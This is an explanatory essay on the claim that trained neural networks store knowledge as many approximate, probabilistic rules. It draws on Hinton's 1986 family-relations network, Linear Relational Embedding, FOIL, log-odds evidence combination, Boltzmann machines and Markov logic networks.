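# Trained neural networks as large collections of approximate, probabilistic rules

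## What does the claim say?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets gradually from examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on such networks, has argued since the 1980s that a trained network holds its knowledge as a vast number of weak regularities, each only roughly true, which together produce sensible answers. Other connectionists (researchers who explain thinking by networks of simple connected units) defend versions of the same view. The view is also a proposal about what it means to know something that nobody, including the knower, can write down.

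In the 2012 course slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning, Lecture 1a*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky give the simple example of a program that estimates how likely a credit-card payment is to be fraudulent. "There may not be any rules that are both simple and reliable," they write, so the program must "combine a very large number of weak rules". One weak rule might be that a card used in a new country is slightly more likely to be stolen, though most such cards belong to people on holiday. Other signs might be several purchases at electronics shops within an hour, or a tiny test payment just before a large one. A bank would anger its customers if it blocked cards on any one of these signs, but would act too late if it waited for conclusive evidence. Hinton and colleagues give thieves' changing habits as another reason to let a program learn from new data.

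### Units, weights and features

The basic component of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron: a small calculation that takes in several numbers and puts out one. Each connection into a unit has a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and in which direction. The unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple function. One common choice is

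$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the formula for $y$ squeezes any total, however large or negative, into a number between 0 and 1.

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton gave the podcast host Mounk the example of a unit connected to six pixels of a grey image, three in a column on the left and three in a column on the right. The left-hand pixels have large positive weights and the right-hand pixels have large negative ones. If both columns are equally bright, their contributions cancel and the unit stays off. If only the left column is bright, the unit turns on, marking a small vertical edge. The edge is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents by the activity of one unit or a pattern of units.

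Further layers of units take these features as their inputs. Two rows of edges that meet at a point might be a beak, and a ring of edges might be an eye. As Hinton remarked to Mounk, a possible beak is only weak evidence for a bird, since the corner of a table can have the same shape. A possible beak and a possible eye in the right relative positions might be the head of a bird. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the training examples specify only the inputs and the desired outputs.

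The 2012 slides explain why a network needs intermediate features by describing a digit reader that has none. Each inked pixel votes for the digits it is connected to, more strongly for some than for others, and the digit with the most votes wins. This amounts to using one rigid template per digit, and handwriting varies too much for that to work. The network must first learn to detect features such as loops and strokes, which then vote in place of the pixels.

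Training works by error correction. In the digit reader, the procedure shows the network an image, raises the weights from the inked pixels to the correct digit, and lowers the weights from those same pixels to whichever digit the network guessed. (When the guess is right, the two changes cancel.) A network with hidden layers needs a more complex method, and the standard one is backpropagation, because the examples don't specify what each hidden unit should do. Suppose a partly trained network gives a picture of a bird a 55 per cent chance of being a bird. The procedure sends the error backwards through the layers and uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would reduce the error or add to it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly. Hinton told Mounk that a single step aims to raise the answer to 55.001 per cent. Nobody writes a rule about beaks, and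 the network ends up with whatever regularities reduced the error over a great many examples.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a 2023 radio interview, Hinton described the vector for "cat" as a pattern of activity that captures a lot of information about the word, including its similarity to other words. The model uses these vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training needs no human labels because the next token in any document is the correct answer.

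For years the standard way to predict the next word was to count how often each triple of words occurred in a large body of text, then use the first two words to predict the third. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning, Lecture 4a*, point out that someone who has read "the cat got squashed in the garden on friday" should find it easier to predict the words of "the dog got flattened in the yard on monday". Triple counts capture almost none of the similarity between these sentences. A network that represents "cat" and "dog" by overlapping features can apply what it learned from one sentence to the other, so its regularities concern kinds of things rather than particular words.

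Most current language models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head. A head compares a vector for the current token with vectors for the tokens before it, turns the similarity scores into shares that add up to one, and blends in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those shares. In "Maria lent Tom her bicycle because he", a head processing "he" might give "Tom" most of the total. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, each with its own learned weights. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said that the simple networks of the 1960s could not compute whether two inputs were the same, and that networks are much more powerful when they can compare vectors as a basic operation.

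### Symbolic AI, hard rules and soft rules

When Hinton began his doctorate in 1972, "AI" meant symbolic AI. University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton's lecture on AI* (2025) summarizes his account of this approach, which treats intelligence as "a system of rules for manipulating symbols". A symbolic program stores facts as sentences in an unambiguous language and applies stored rules to them to derive new facts. The symbols carry no information beyond their identity, so the program can only check whether two of them are the same.

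Hinton and colleagues write out a typical rule of this sort:

(x has-mother y) & (y has-husband z) ⇒ (x has-father z)

A hard rule is an explicit if-then statement that always applies when its condition holds. For example, if Colin's mother is Victoria and Victoria's husband is James, then Colin's father is James. A soft rule usually holds but has exceptions, so it makes an answer more or less likely without settling it. For example, a restaurant with a queue outside probably serves good food, but the queue may be there because the kitchen is slow.

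The rule about fathers holds without exception only in the orderly family trees of the exercise. In a family with a remarriage, James may be Colin's stepfather. A symbolic programmer can add an exception to the rule, and later an exception to that exception. Connectionists expect most everyday knowledge to need endless exceptions of this kind, so they prefer to start with regularities that each have a strength.

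Part of the dispute was about learning, which is easy to confuse with the question of whether rules should be hard or soft. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI and his colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, took seriously an embarrassing result in speech recognition. An elaborate system of propositions and rules had done worse than a hidden Markov model, a fairly crude statistical model of sequences. Because the hidden Markov model had a learning algorithm, the result supports learning from data at least as much as it supports soft rules.

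An explicit rule doesn't have to be hard. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used written rules, each with a number expressing how far its conclusion could be trusted. Conversely, Hinton conceded to the computer scientist Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that a neural network can mimic a system that learns discrete rules. He claimed that networks work just as well when the rules are "just usually true", because they then go by the preponderance of the evidence, which is much harder to do in logic. Whether a rule is hard or soft is therefore a separate question from whether a system holds it as a sentence or only implicitly, in its weights. Hinton's claim concerns rules that are soft and implicit.

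### Three readings of the claim

The claim is that a trained network's knowledge consists of a very large number of soft rules, held in its weights, and that the network reaches an answer by combining the rules that apply to the case. On his fraud slide, Hinton makes a point about the task, which is that any good fraud detector would have to combine weak rules, whether or not it was a neural network. Speaking to Mitchell, he described an actual network, a small one he had trained on family relationships in the 1980s, as having learned "a whole bunch of little rules". But in another podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that a language model's knowledge lies in its vectors and the way their elements interact, "Not in symbolic rules". These remarks are consistent if the little rules are soft and nobody wrote them as sentences. It is still unclear how literally to take the word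 "rule", so it helps to separate behavioural, mechanistic and philosophical readings of the claim.

On the behavioural reading, a network acts as if it pooled many soft rules, whatever its internal mechanism, so the evidence comes from its outputs alone. Changing one clue in a card transaction should usually move the estimated probability of fraud a little. Several weak clues should be able to outweigh a strong opposing one, and most verdicts should stay the same if any single clue is removed. Mistakes should occur where a normally good clue misleads, as when a table corner looks like a beak. It would count against this reading if a network correctly answered every new instance of a problem with a strict rule, however odd the instance looked. Slides by Hinton and colleagues suggest that brain-like parallel computation should be bad at such problems, such as 23 × 71, but good at vision.

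An experiment that Hinton described to Sana fits the behavioural reading. He trained a network on handwritten digits after giving half of the training images a wrong label, and he kept each wrong label fixed so that repeated viewing could not average it away. The network still reached an error rate of 5 per cent or less. A learner that accepted only simple rules true of every example would have found none in this data. But the result supports the behavioural reading less than it seems to, because a much simpler program could also have coped with much of the noise. If the wrong labels were scattered over the other nine digits, the program could simply have averaged all the images with each label, which would give it ten averages rather than a vast collection of rules. Almost any decent probabilistic predictor fits the behavioural reading, including a huge table that listed a probability of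 fraud for every possible transaction and contained no rules.

The mechanistic reading excludes the table. It holds that the internals of a network divide into parts that each implement one rule, where a part might be a unit, a pattern of units, a group of weights or an attention head. To support it, a researcher would have to identify a part, state its rule in advance, and then carry out a causal intervention, which means changing the part to see what the output depends on. The network's answers should change on the cases the rule covers and hardly anywhere else. The parts should also add up to most of what the network can do, since a few clear examples among billions of weights would leave most of its knowledge unexplained. If every intervention slightly changed answers of all kinds, or if the parts with a clear job accounted for only a small fraction of the output, that would count against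 the mechanistic reading, even for a network that passed every behavioural test.

Hinton's teaching examples can make this reading seem better supported than it is. His bird recogniser, with units for beaks and eyes, is a network he would design by hand. When Mounk objected that it sounded as though somebody was feeding rules into the system, Hinton replied that he was describing the target of learning, so the example does not describe anything found inside a trained network. The 2012 course also gives a reason for doubt. Hinton and colleagues think a network probably uses many neurons for each concept and each neuron for many concepts, an arrangement they call a distributed representation. One rule may then depend on thousands of weights that also serve other rules. Such a rule can still exist and respond to an intervention, but nobody will find it by inspecting units one at a time.

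On the philosophical reading, to know a rule or understand something is to have such a store. Hinton accepts a strong form of this. He told Sana that understanding, in brains as much as in language models, is knowing how to convert symbols into vectors and how the elements of those vectors should interact to predict the next one. An example comes from the conversation with Mounk. Competent speakers of English put "little" before "red" in "the little red house" without consulting any rule, and ChatGPT gets the order right although no programmer told it which kind of adjective comes first. Most people would grant that the speakers know the rule. This is usually called tacit knowledge, because the rule guides what they do although they do not state it. If such guidance is enough for the speakers to know the rule, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for the model.

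An opponent has to find a difference between speaker and model that matters to knowing. One candidate is that the speaker can hear "the red little house" as a mistake, correct herself, and accept the grammarian's rule as a fair statement of what she had been doing. Experiments can show whether a language model does anything equivalent, but neither they nor measurements of the weights can show whether knowing a rule requires it. For the same reason, the philosophical reading could still be true if the mechanistic one turned out to be false. If the soft rules in a network proved impossible to separate, a defender could still say that the weights as a whole embody the knowledge, much as English speakers counted as knowing the order of adjectives long before anyone could look inside a brain.

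## How did a small network learn family relations without being given rules?

The "little rules" that Hinton described to Mitchell come from an experiment he ran at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s. Other connectionists had already built networks that generalized sensibly to new cases, but their good results depended on the experimenters deciding beforehand which concepts should have similar patterns of activity. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that training alone could produce suitable patterns. He used the family relationships in two families, a subject small enough to check by hand.

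### Two families, 104 facts

One family is English and the other Italian, with twelve people in each. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret and Jennifer marries Charles, and neither couple has children. The Italian tree has the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the other family. Victoria's is Lucia, and Colin's is Alfonso.

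Hinton described the trees with twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. An uncle's wife counts as an aunt. The network is given the first two terms of a triple such as (Colin has-aunt Jennifer) and has to supply the third. The trees yield 112 triples, but Hinton counted 104 facts because he treated a question and all its answers as one fact, and eight questions have two answers (each of the four grandchildren has two aunts and two uncles). Later accounts use both figures for the same data.

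The network has five layers, and activity flows only from the input towards the output.

| Layer | Units | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the person, 12 for the relation | One unit comes on in each group |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relation | Redescribes the person and the relation as patterns |
| Third | 12 | Combines the two patterns |
| Fourth | 6 | Describes the answer as a pattern |
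| Output | 24 | One unit for each possible answer |

Each name has its own input unit, so the input doesn't show that Colin is more similar to Charlotte than to Maria. In real life, a person's size or hair would give clues to their sex, but Hinton deliberately removed all such cues to make the problem hard. The second layer is a bottleneck with only six units for 24 people, so the network must represent people by patterns that share units.

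Hinton set the weights to small random numbers and trained the network by backpropagation on 100 of the 104 facts. In each sweep, he ran all 100 through the network, added up the errors, and adjusted every weight slightly. After 1,500 sweeps, the network gave every correct answer an activity above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2. Fewer than 600 sweeps would have been enough, but he trained for longer because he was also shrinking every weight by 0.2 per cent after each adjustment, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This made the final weights much easier to interpret.

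### What the hidden units came to encode

Hinton worked out what the six person units were doing by looking at the weights from the 24 names. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with high activity at one end of the family, intermediate activity for the parents, and low activity at the other end. A third encoded the branch of the family, separating Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles from the rest of the English tree and their counterparts from the rest of the Italian one. The training data had no labels for nationality, generation or branch. The network learned these features because they helped it predict the answers. For instance, every relative of an English person in the data is English, so a unit that encodes nationality halves the number of candidates.

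Hinton suggested describing each unit by listing the people for whom it is active. This avoids the question of whether a unit that responds to old people understands what "old" means. Each list divides the 24 people into two sets, and a unit is good if its sets make the regularities of the family easy to state.

Most of the six units did not encode nationality, so Colin and Alfonso had very similar patterns. Any adjustment that improved the answers about Colin therefore tended to improve the answers about Alfonso. Because of this sharing, the output unit for the correct person's counterpart in the other family was also slightly active in all four test questions.

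None of the six person units encoded sex, even though the network has to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton explained that all twelve relation words fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person asked about adds nothing. For example, Christopher and Penelope have the same son and daughter, and only Christopher can be asked about a wife and only Penelope about a husband. One of the six relation units only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton thought the person units would have been under more pressure to encode sex if the relations had included "spouse". The features thus reflect what this set of questions required, which need not match the facts people would consider important about a person.

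### One question, layer by layer

Suppose the question is who Colin's aunts are. The input units for Colin and has-aunt turn on, and the other 34 stay off. In the second layer, the pattern for Colin marks him as English and a member of the youngest generation, while the pattern for has-aunt marks the answer as female and one generation up. The third layer combines these features, so that "youngest generation" and "one generation up" together favour the middle generation, and Colin being English favours an English answer. The fourth layer then describes the answer roughly, as an English woman of the middle generation, and the output units for people who fit that description become active.

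Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria all fit, but Victoria is Colin's mother. In the trained network, only Margaret's and Jennifer's units become strongly active, so some further feature must distinguish aunts from mothers, and Hinton does not identify it. The input side has a similar gap. Victoria and Margaret have the same nationality, generation and branch but different husbands, so the person units must encode some distinction beyond the three he names. His account is convincing for what it covers, but it does not explain how the network reaches all its answers.

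### Micro-inferences and the hard rule

Hinton called a step such as "youngest generation, and one generation up, so middle generation" a micro-inference. It derives some features of the missing item from some features of the known ones, and the network can reuse it across many facts. In his example, a unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as has-husband does in these conventional families. The unit then makes "old" more likely in the answer. If the network learns enough about a newcomer, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too, although no training fact mentions him.

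A program using the hard rule that a mother's husband is the father finds Colin's father by looking up his mother, Victoria, and then her husband, James. The rule works for any family once someone enters the facts, but it cannot identify Colin's father if Victoria's marriage is missing from the records. The network instead builds a description of the father from the patterns for "Colin" and "has-father", without looking up Victoria, and James fits that description best. It may still answer correctly when a fact is missing, because many other facts have shaped the same weights. But it cannot handle a new family without further training, or even a thirteenth English relative, since that person would have no input unit.

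In *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), Hinton gave two more micro-inferences: the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Neither has a single exception in these trees. They are weak only in the sense that each settles very little, since "Italian" still leaves twelve candidates. The fraud clues in Hinton's course are weak because they are often wrong, which is a different matter. The family network is therefore a good illustration of many partial regularities combining to fix an answer, but a poor illustration of rules that are "just usually true". What is soft about it is the machinery, in which features raise or lower the activity of other units by degrees. (The arithmetic of such sums belongs with the question of how weights can act as rules with strengths.)

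Hinton wrote in 1989 that "a fairly small number" of micro-inferences could capture much of the information about the two families, so this experiment does not show a vast number of rules. He also never displayed a micro-inference. The published diagrams show the weights into the person units and the relation units, but not the weights into and out of the third layer, where the micro-inferences would have to be. Hinton inferred the micro-inferences from the features on either side. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the best-known paper on the network, says more cautiously that the regularities are "captured by the interactions of these units", which would be accurate even if no single unit carried out any one inference.

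### Searching for rules, searching for weights

In their course slides, Hinton and colleagues present the network as another way of searching for the same knowledge. A program that looks for symbolic rules has to choose from a very large set of separate possibilities. Twelve relations allow 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 rules with two conditions and a conclusion, like the one about fathers, and allowing longer rules multiplies the number further. Changing a single relation can also turn a rule that is always right into one that is always wrong, as happens when "brother" replaces "husband" in the rule about fathers, because the mother's brother is an uncle.

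Weights can change by tiny amounts, so backpropagation can improve the network gradually from a random start, passing through many partly correct states. The features and the inferences develop together. A unit for generation is of little use until later weights use its output, which they can do only once the unit begins to separate the generations.

Hinton compared this with the way scientists arrive at laws. A chemist cannot state the laws of acids and bases without terms such as "acid", "base" and "salt", which group together substances that look nothing alike. If nobody supplies the terms, the chemist has the much harder task of finding terms and laws at the same time, using rough definitions to formulate a law and then using the apparent exceptions to sharpen the definitions. Hinton thought the gradual adjustment of weights was analogous to this process.

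He also acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because scientists would not normally accept a theory made up of "a very large number of statistical 'laws'", especially if working out its predictions took heavy computation. A chemist can test a law on its own, explain it to a student and apply it to a new substance, but nobody can do this with a micro-inference spread over the weights of a network, at least until somebody finds a way to extract it.

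### How well did it generalize?

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out, then repeated the procedure starting from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. An answer counted as right only if all 24 output units fell on the correct side of 0.5, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. Simple association would not have helped either, because the person in each test question had appeared in the training data with various relatives but never with the correct answer. A learner that relied on which names go together would therefore have treated the correct answer as less likely.

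Seven out of eight is still a small result, especially since the eight answers are two networks' responses to the same four questions. Rumelhart and colleagues state that the network generalizes correctly to the four facts and do not mention the run with an error. Hinton's later accounts give lower scores. The slides by Hinton and colleagues put the score at about three quarters, and when teaching the example, Hinton said he had trained on 108 of the 112 triples several times and got two or three of the remaining four right. He attributed the errors to a lack of data and expected that, with thousands of relationships available, a network would need to train on only a small percentage of them.

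*Family trees / kinship task*, a modern re-run, averaged only 1.9 out of 4 over ten random starts. This is weak evidence about the original network because the re-run used different units and a different measure of error, and four of its ten networks never fully learned their training facts.

The most direct criticism comes from Hinton himself. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000), Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton report that the 1986 network had trouble when more than four triples were missing from the training set. They also fault the design because nothing guaranteed that the second-layer features, which describe the person in the question, would match those in the fourth layer, which describe the answer. The network might in effect learn about Victoria twice, separately for each role.

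### Linear Relational Embedding

Their replacement, Linear Relational Embedding, gives each person one vector, which it uses on either side of a relation. Each relation is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. To answer a question, the program multiplies the person's vector by the relation's matrix and picks the person whose vector is nearest to the result.

Paccanaro and Hinton explain the idea with arithmetic on a dial numbered 0 to 9, with the numbers 36 degrees apart. "Add 3" is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252 degrees) and works for every other starting number. Nine such operations on ten numbers give 90 possible sums. They trained the system on 70 of these, and it found an equivalent arrangement of its own and completed all 90.

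The obvious way to train such a system is to minimize the distance between the computed point and the correct answer. This fails, because the distance is zero if every vector is zero. The method instead turns distances into probabilities. For a person $a$, a relation $R$ and a candidate answer $b$, the probability is

$$P(b \mid a, R) = \frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_{v} e^{-\lVert Ra-v\rVert^2}}$$

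where the sum runs over all the people. Training raises the probability of the correct answers, which both pulls them towards the computed point and pushes rival candidates away. In one solution, the point for Colin's aunts lay about 1.6 units from Jennifer and from Margaret, and more than 3 units from anyone else.

With only three numbers per person, the system completed all 112 triples even when 12 were left out of its training. It could name Colin's aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, even when both facts were among those left out. To do this, it had to learn from the other triples what "aunt" means and where all three people belong in the tree. The system also worked on a branch of one author's own family, with 49 people and 644 triples. Errors there increased only slowly as the researchers left out more of the data.

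This improvement in generalization bears on the claim about little rules because it came when the design forced the system to treat all 24 people uniformly, as a hard rule does. Each relation's matrix applies in the same way to everyone, so it behaves more like one general operation than a collection of separate micro-inferences.

In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton report that almost all the remaining errors on the larger family came from treating a person's siblings as the children of that person's parents. This is correct except that it makes everyone their own brother or sister. They point out that nothing in the data specified that people can't be their own siblings. A written rule needs only one more condition to exclude this, that the two people be different.

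The 1986 experiment also did not show whether the network could recognize that a question has no answer, because Hinton tested it only on answerable questions. Twenty-four people and twelve relations give 288 possible questions, as Hinton (1990) notes in *Kinship domain (relational)*, and only 104 of them have answers. Christopher, for example, has no father in the tree. Paccanaro and Hinton argued that a proper test should include unanswerable questions. They added a "don't know" option to their system and fitted it with some extra examples. The system then responded correctly to every possible question about the two small families.

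### The same task with explicit rules

The strongest challenge came from FOIL, a program that learned the kind of rules the network was supposed to do without. J. Ross Quinlan originally wrote it to tackle Hinton's family task, and described it in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990). FOIL starts with a rule that covers everything, then repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the true examples from the false ones. Like the network, it learned from 100 of the 104 facts, and Quinlan counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all 24 people. Over 20 trials with different random splits, FOIL got 78 of 80 test questions right. Each trial took about 11 seconds on a workstation of the time, so searching through discrete rules was not as hard as it had seemed, at least for a program that uses statistics to guide its search instead of trying every combination.

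FOIL's 78 out of 80 against Hinton's 7 out of 8 is, on its own, only weak evidence that FOIL was better. If the two methods were equally good and their three errors fell at random among the 88 answers, at least one would fall among Hinton's eight about a quarter of the time. But Hinton's later scores of two or three out of four make it hard to doubt that FOIL was better at this task.

FOIL could build rules only from the relations it was given. It could define "aunt" in terms of "mother" and "sister", but it could not introduce a new term such as "generation". Hinton's network learned to represent generation during training, although nobody had specified that feature. The comparison with FOIL therefore does not weaken the 1986 experiment as a demonstration that training can discover useful features.

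The network's success is much weaker as evidence for soft rules, because kinship in these trees has no exceptions. A mother's husband is always the father, so a correct rule learned from some people holds for all the others, and giving it a strength adds nothing. The data also contain no noise that could explain a wrong answer. The most a network can do here is match the hard rules, and this one fell slightly short. It shows that a network without stored rules can come close to rule-governed answers, but testing whether soft rules have any advantage requires a domain where hard rules sometimes fail.

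Early comparisons suggest that neural and symbolic methods are more evenly matched on practical data. Mooney and colleagues (1989), in *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms*, tested backpropagation against ID3, an earlier program of Quinlan's that learns explicit decision procedures. The two were about equally accurate on new examples, with some evidence that backpropagation did better on noisy data. In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, a comparison on five large data sets, backpropagation was slightly more accurate but took much longer to train. Explicit rules can tolerate some error too. On a chess problem, FOIL learned rules that missed 2 of the 32 illegal positions in its training data and still classified more than 95 per cent of 10,000 new positions correctly.

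In a 1989 survey, Hinton recommended backpropagation for domains that contain both regularities and exceptions, and gave English spelling as an example. Most letters follow some pattern, but no sensible rule predicts how the "o" in "women" is pronounced. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained a network with 80 hidden units to pronounce each letter using the three letters on either side as context. On words it had not been trained on, the network did about as well as a conventional program with a large number of hand-written rules.

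## How can weights act as rules with strengths?

Each unit in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's pronunciation network does little more than add up weighted inputs. Such a sum can act as a set of soft rules only if each weight measures the strength of a piece of evidence and the total gives a reasonable degree of belief. In *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) worked out when these conditions hold. In the simplest case, a single logistic unit computes exactly the probability that a hypothesis is true.

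### Adding up evidence

The addition works on log-odds rather than probabilities. The odds of fraud are the probability that a payment is fraudulent divided by the probability that it is not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.8 about 1.4, and a probability of 0.01 about −4.6.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simple in this form. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the clue turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. To take account of a clue, one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a hypothesis $h$ and clues $e_1$ to $e_n$,

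$$\ln\frac{P(h\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{not }h\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \ln\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not }h)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(e_i\mid h)}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }h)}$$

provided that the clues are independent. This means that among fraudulent payments, and likewise among honest ones, the presence of one clue makes no other clue more or less likely.

The right-hand side has the same form as a unit's total, $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The constant $b$ is the log-odds before any clue, each weight $w_i$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and $x_i$ is 1 when the clue is present. The unit then applies the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns the log-odds $z$ back into a probability.

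Suppose one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99, and a suspicious payment shows three independent clues.

| | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | 1 to 99 | −4.595 |
| Tiny test payment beforehand | 10 | +2.303 |
| New country | 5 | +1.609 |
| Several electronics shops within an hour | 8 | +2.079 |
| Total | 400 to 99 | +1.396 |

Log-odds of 1.396 correspond to a probability of 0.80. No single clue would raise the probability to 10 per cent, and the strongest two together would raise it only to 45 per cent. The electronics clue always adds 2.079 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on which other clues are present. It raises the probability from 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent when it is the only clue, and from 34 per cent to 80 per cent when the other two are also present.

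A weight can also be large enough to make a clue practically conclusive. With a weight of 20, the test payment alone would raise the probability of fraud above 99.9999%. Soft and nearly hard rules therefore differ only in the size of their weights, and training can make a weight any size.

Hinton and Sejnowski noticed that this simple version doesn't account for absent clues. If a test payment precedes 30 per cent of frauds and 3 per cent of honest payments, its absence is weak evidence that a payment is honest, with a likelihood ratio of 70 to 97, or −0.33 in log-odds. They added this amount to the unit's constant and raised the weight from 2.30 to 2.63 to compensate, so that the clue's presence still adds 2.30 overall. The weight now reflects both what the clue's presence indicates and what its absence does.

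### When two clues are really one

Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the bank buys a second alert service that detects exactly the same test payments as the first. A plain sum would count each test payment twice. A payment with all the clues would have log-odds of 3.70 and a probability of 0.98, although the bank has learned nothing new.

Training avoids this mistake because it adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error in the final answer, rather than calculating each weight from its own likelihood ratio. The answer is right whenever the weights on the two alerts add up to 2.30, whether they are 1.15 each, 2.30 and 0, or 5 and −2.70. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, because every adjustment is the same for both. Someone inspecting the trained unit would then find two weights of 1.15, each corresponding to a likelihood ratio of about 3, when the true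 ratio is 10. If the weights were 5 and −2.70, they would conclude that one of the two identical alerts was evidence of honesty.

Real clues usually overlap partly. For example, people abroad are also more likely to shop for electronics. Hinton and Sejnowski thought that assuming independence was hard to justify and usually a poor approximation when many hypotheses depend on one another. They recommended using the set of weights that best matches the true probabilities overall, and noted that each weight's correct value then depends on all the others.

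So a single weight is not the probability of a single rule. This is a problem for the mechanistic reading even in a network with one unit and no hidden layer, because the unit's answers can be exactly right while its individual weights are misleading about the strength, or even the direction, of the evidence.

### Constraints among many units

In perception, hypotheses are also evidence for one another. A possible beak makes a possible eye more credible, and vice versa. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) described a network for problems of this kind. They distinguished strong constraints from weak ones. Every solution must satisfy the strong constraints, as in most puzzles, while violating a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Even the best interpretation of an image often violates a few weak constraints. Other connectionists call these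 soft constraints. Each is a preference with a numerical strength, and other preferences can outweigh it.

Each unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on or off, which stands for accepting or rejecting one hypothesis. Connections work in both directions with the same weight. A positive weight favours accepting both hypotheses, and a negative weight counts against accepting both. If $s_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the probability of a complete state $s$ of the network is

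$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all states add up to one. The expression in brackets is a score, the sum of all the preferences that the state satisfies or offends. A state that scores 2 points more than another is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. (The network is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose law relates the probability of a physical state to its energy in the same way.)

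The network searches for a good state by updating one unit at a time. Each unit adds up the weights from the units that are on, puts the total through the logistic function, and switches on with the resulting probability. The fraud detector does the same calculation, but here every unit is both a conclusion and a clue for other units. Because the choice is random, the network sometimes moves to a worse state, which lets it escape from states that no single change would improve. A number called the temperature sets the amount of randomness, and lowering it gradually makes the network settle.

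In this scheme, Ackley and colleagues express the if-then rule "A implies B, with a penalty of 2 points for violation" by subtracting 2 points if A is true and adding 2 points if A and B are both true. Together, these lower the score only when A is true and B is false. If A is true and nothing else affects B, then B is true with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88.

*Harmony Theory* (Smolensky, 1986) describes a closely related network and applies it to electric circuits, which obey strict laws. The network has a layer of features and a layer of "knowledge atoms", each of which favours one combination of feature values. The harmony $H$ of a state measures how well the features agree with the active atoms, and the state's probability is proportional to $e^{H/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Mary Riley and Smolensky used the network to model how an expert answers questions about a circuit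 with a battery and two resistors in series. One such question is what happens to the current and to the voltage across each resistor if the second resistor's resistance rises and the other components stay the same.

Fourteen features record whether each of seven quantities rises, falls or stays the same. Each of the circuit's five equations relates three quantities and allows 13 combinations of changes in them. There is one atom for each combination, which gives 65 atoms. One atom favours "current down, voltage down, resistance up", but none favours "current up, voltage down, resistance up", because Ohm's law rules it out.

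On 28 of 30 runs, the network correctly answered that the current and the voltage across the first resistor fall while the voltage across the second rises. It also settled these quantities in the same order as a program that applied the laws one at a time. The laws therefore describe well both the network's answers and the order in which it reached them, even though the network never looked up a law and applied it.

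The model does not show that a network can learn such laws, because its designers built the atoms by hand from the equations. They also made the atoms so strict that, during most of a run, activating one raised the harmony only if all its connected features matched. An atom connected to six features added about 0.25 to the harmony if all six matched and lowered it by about 0.08 if one did not. Smolensky proved that the correct answer always had the highest harmony, so the two errors came from the random search. Soft rules can therefore come very close to hard rules when their constants are chosen suitably.

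### Written rules with weights

Nothing in this mathematics requires a neural network. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, applied it to sentences of ordinary logic. (The "network" in the title is a graph of which statements depend on which.) Each rule has a numerical weight, and the probability of a possible world $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

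where $n_i(x)$ is the number of cases in which rule $i$ holds. A world where one bird cannot fly breaks the rule "if something is a bird, it flies" once, which makes that world less probable without making it impossible.

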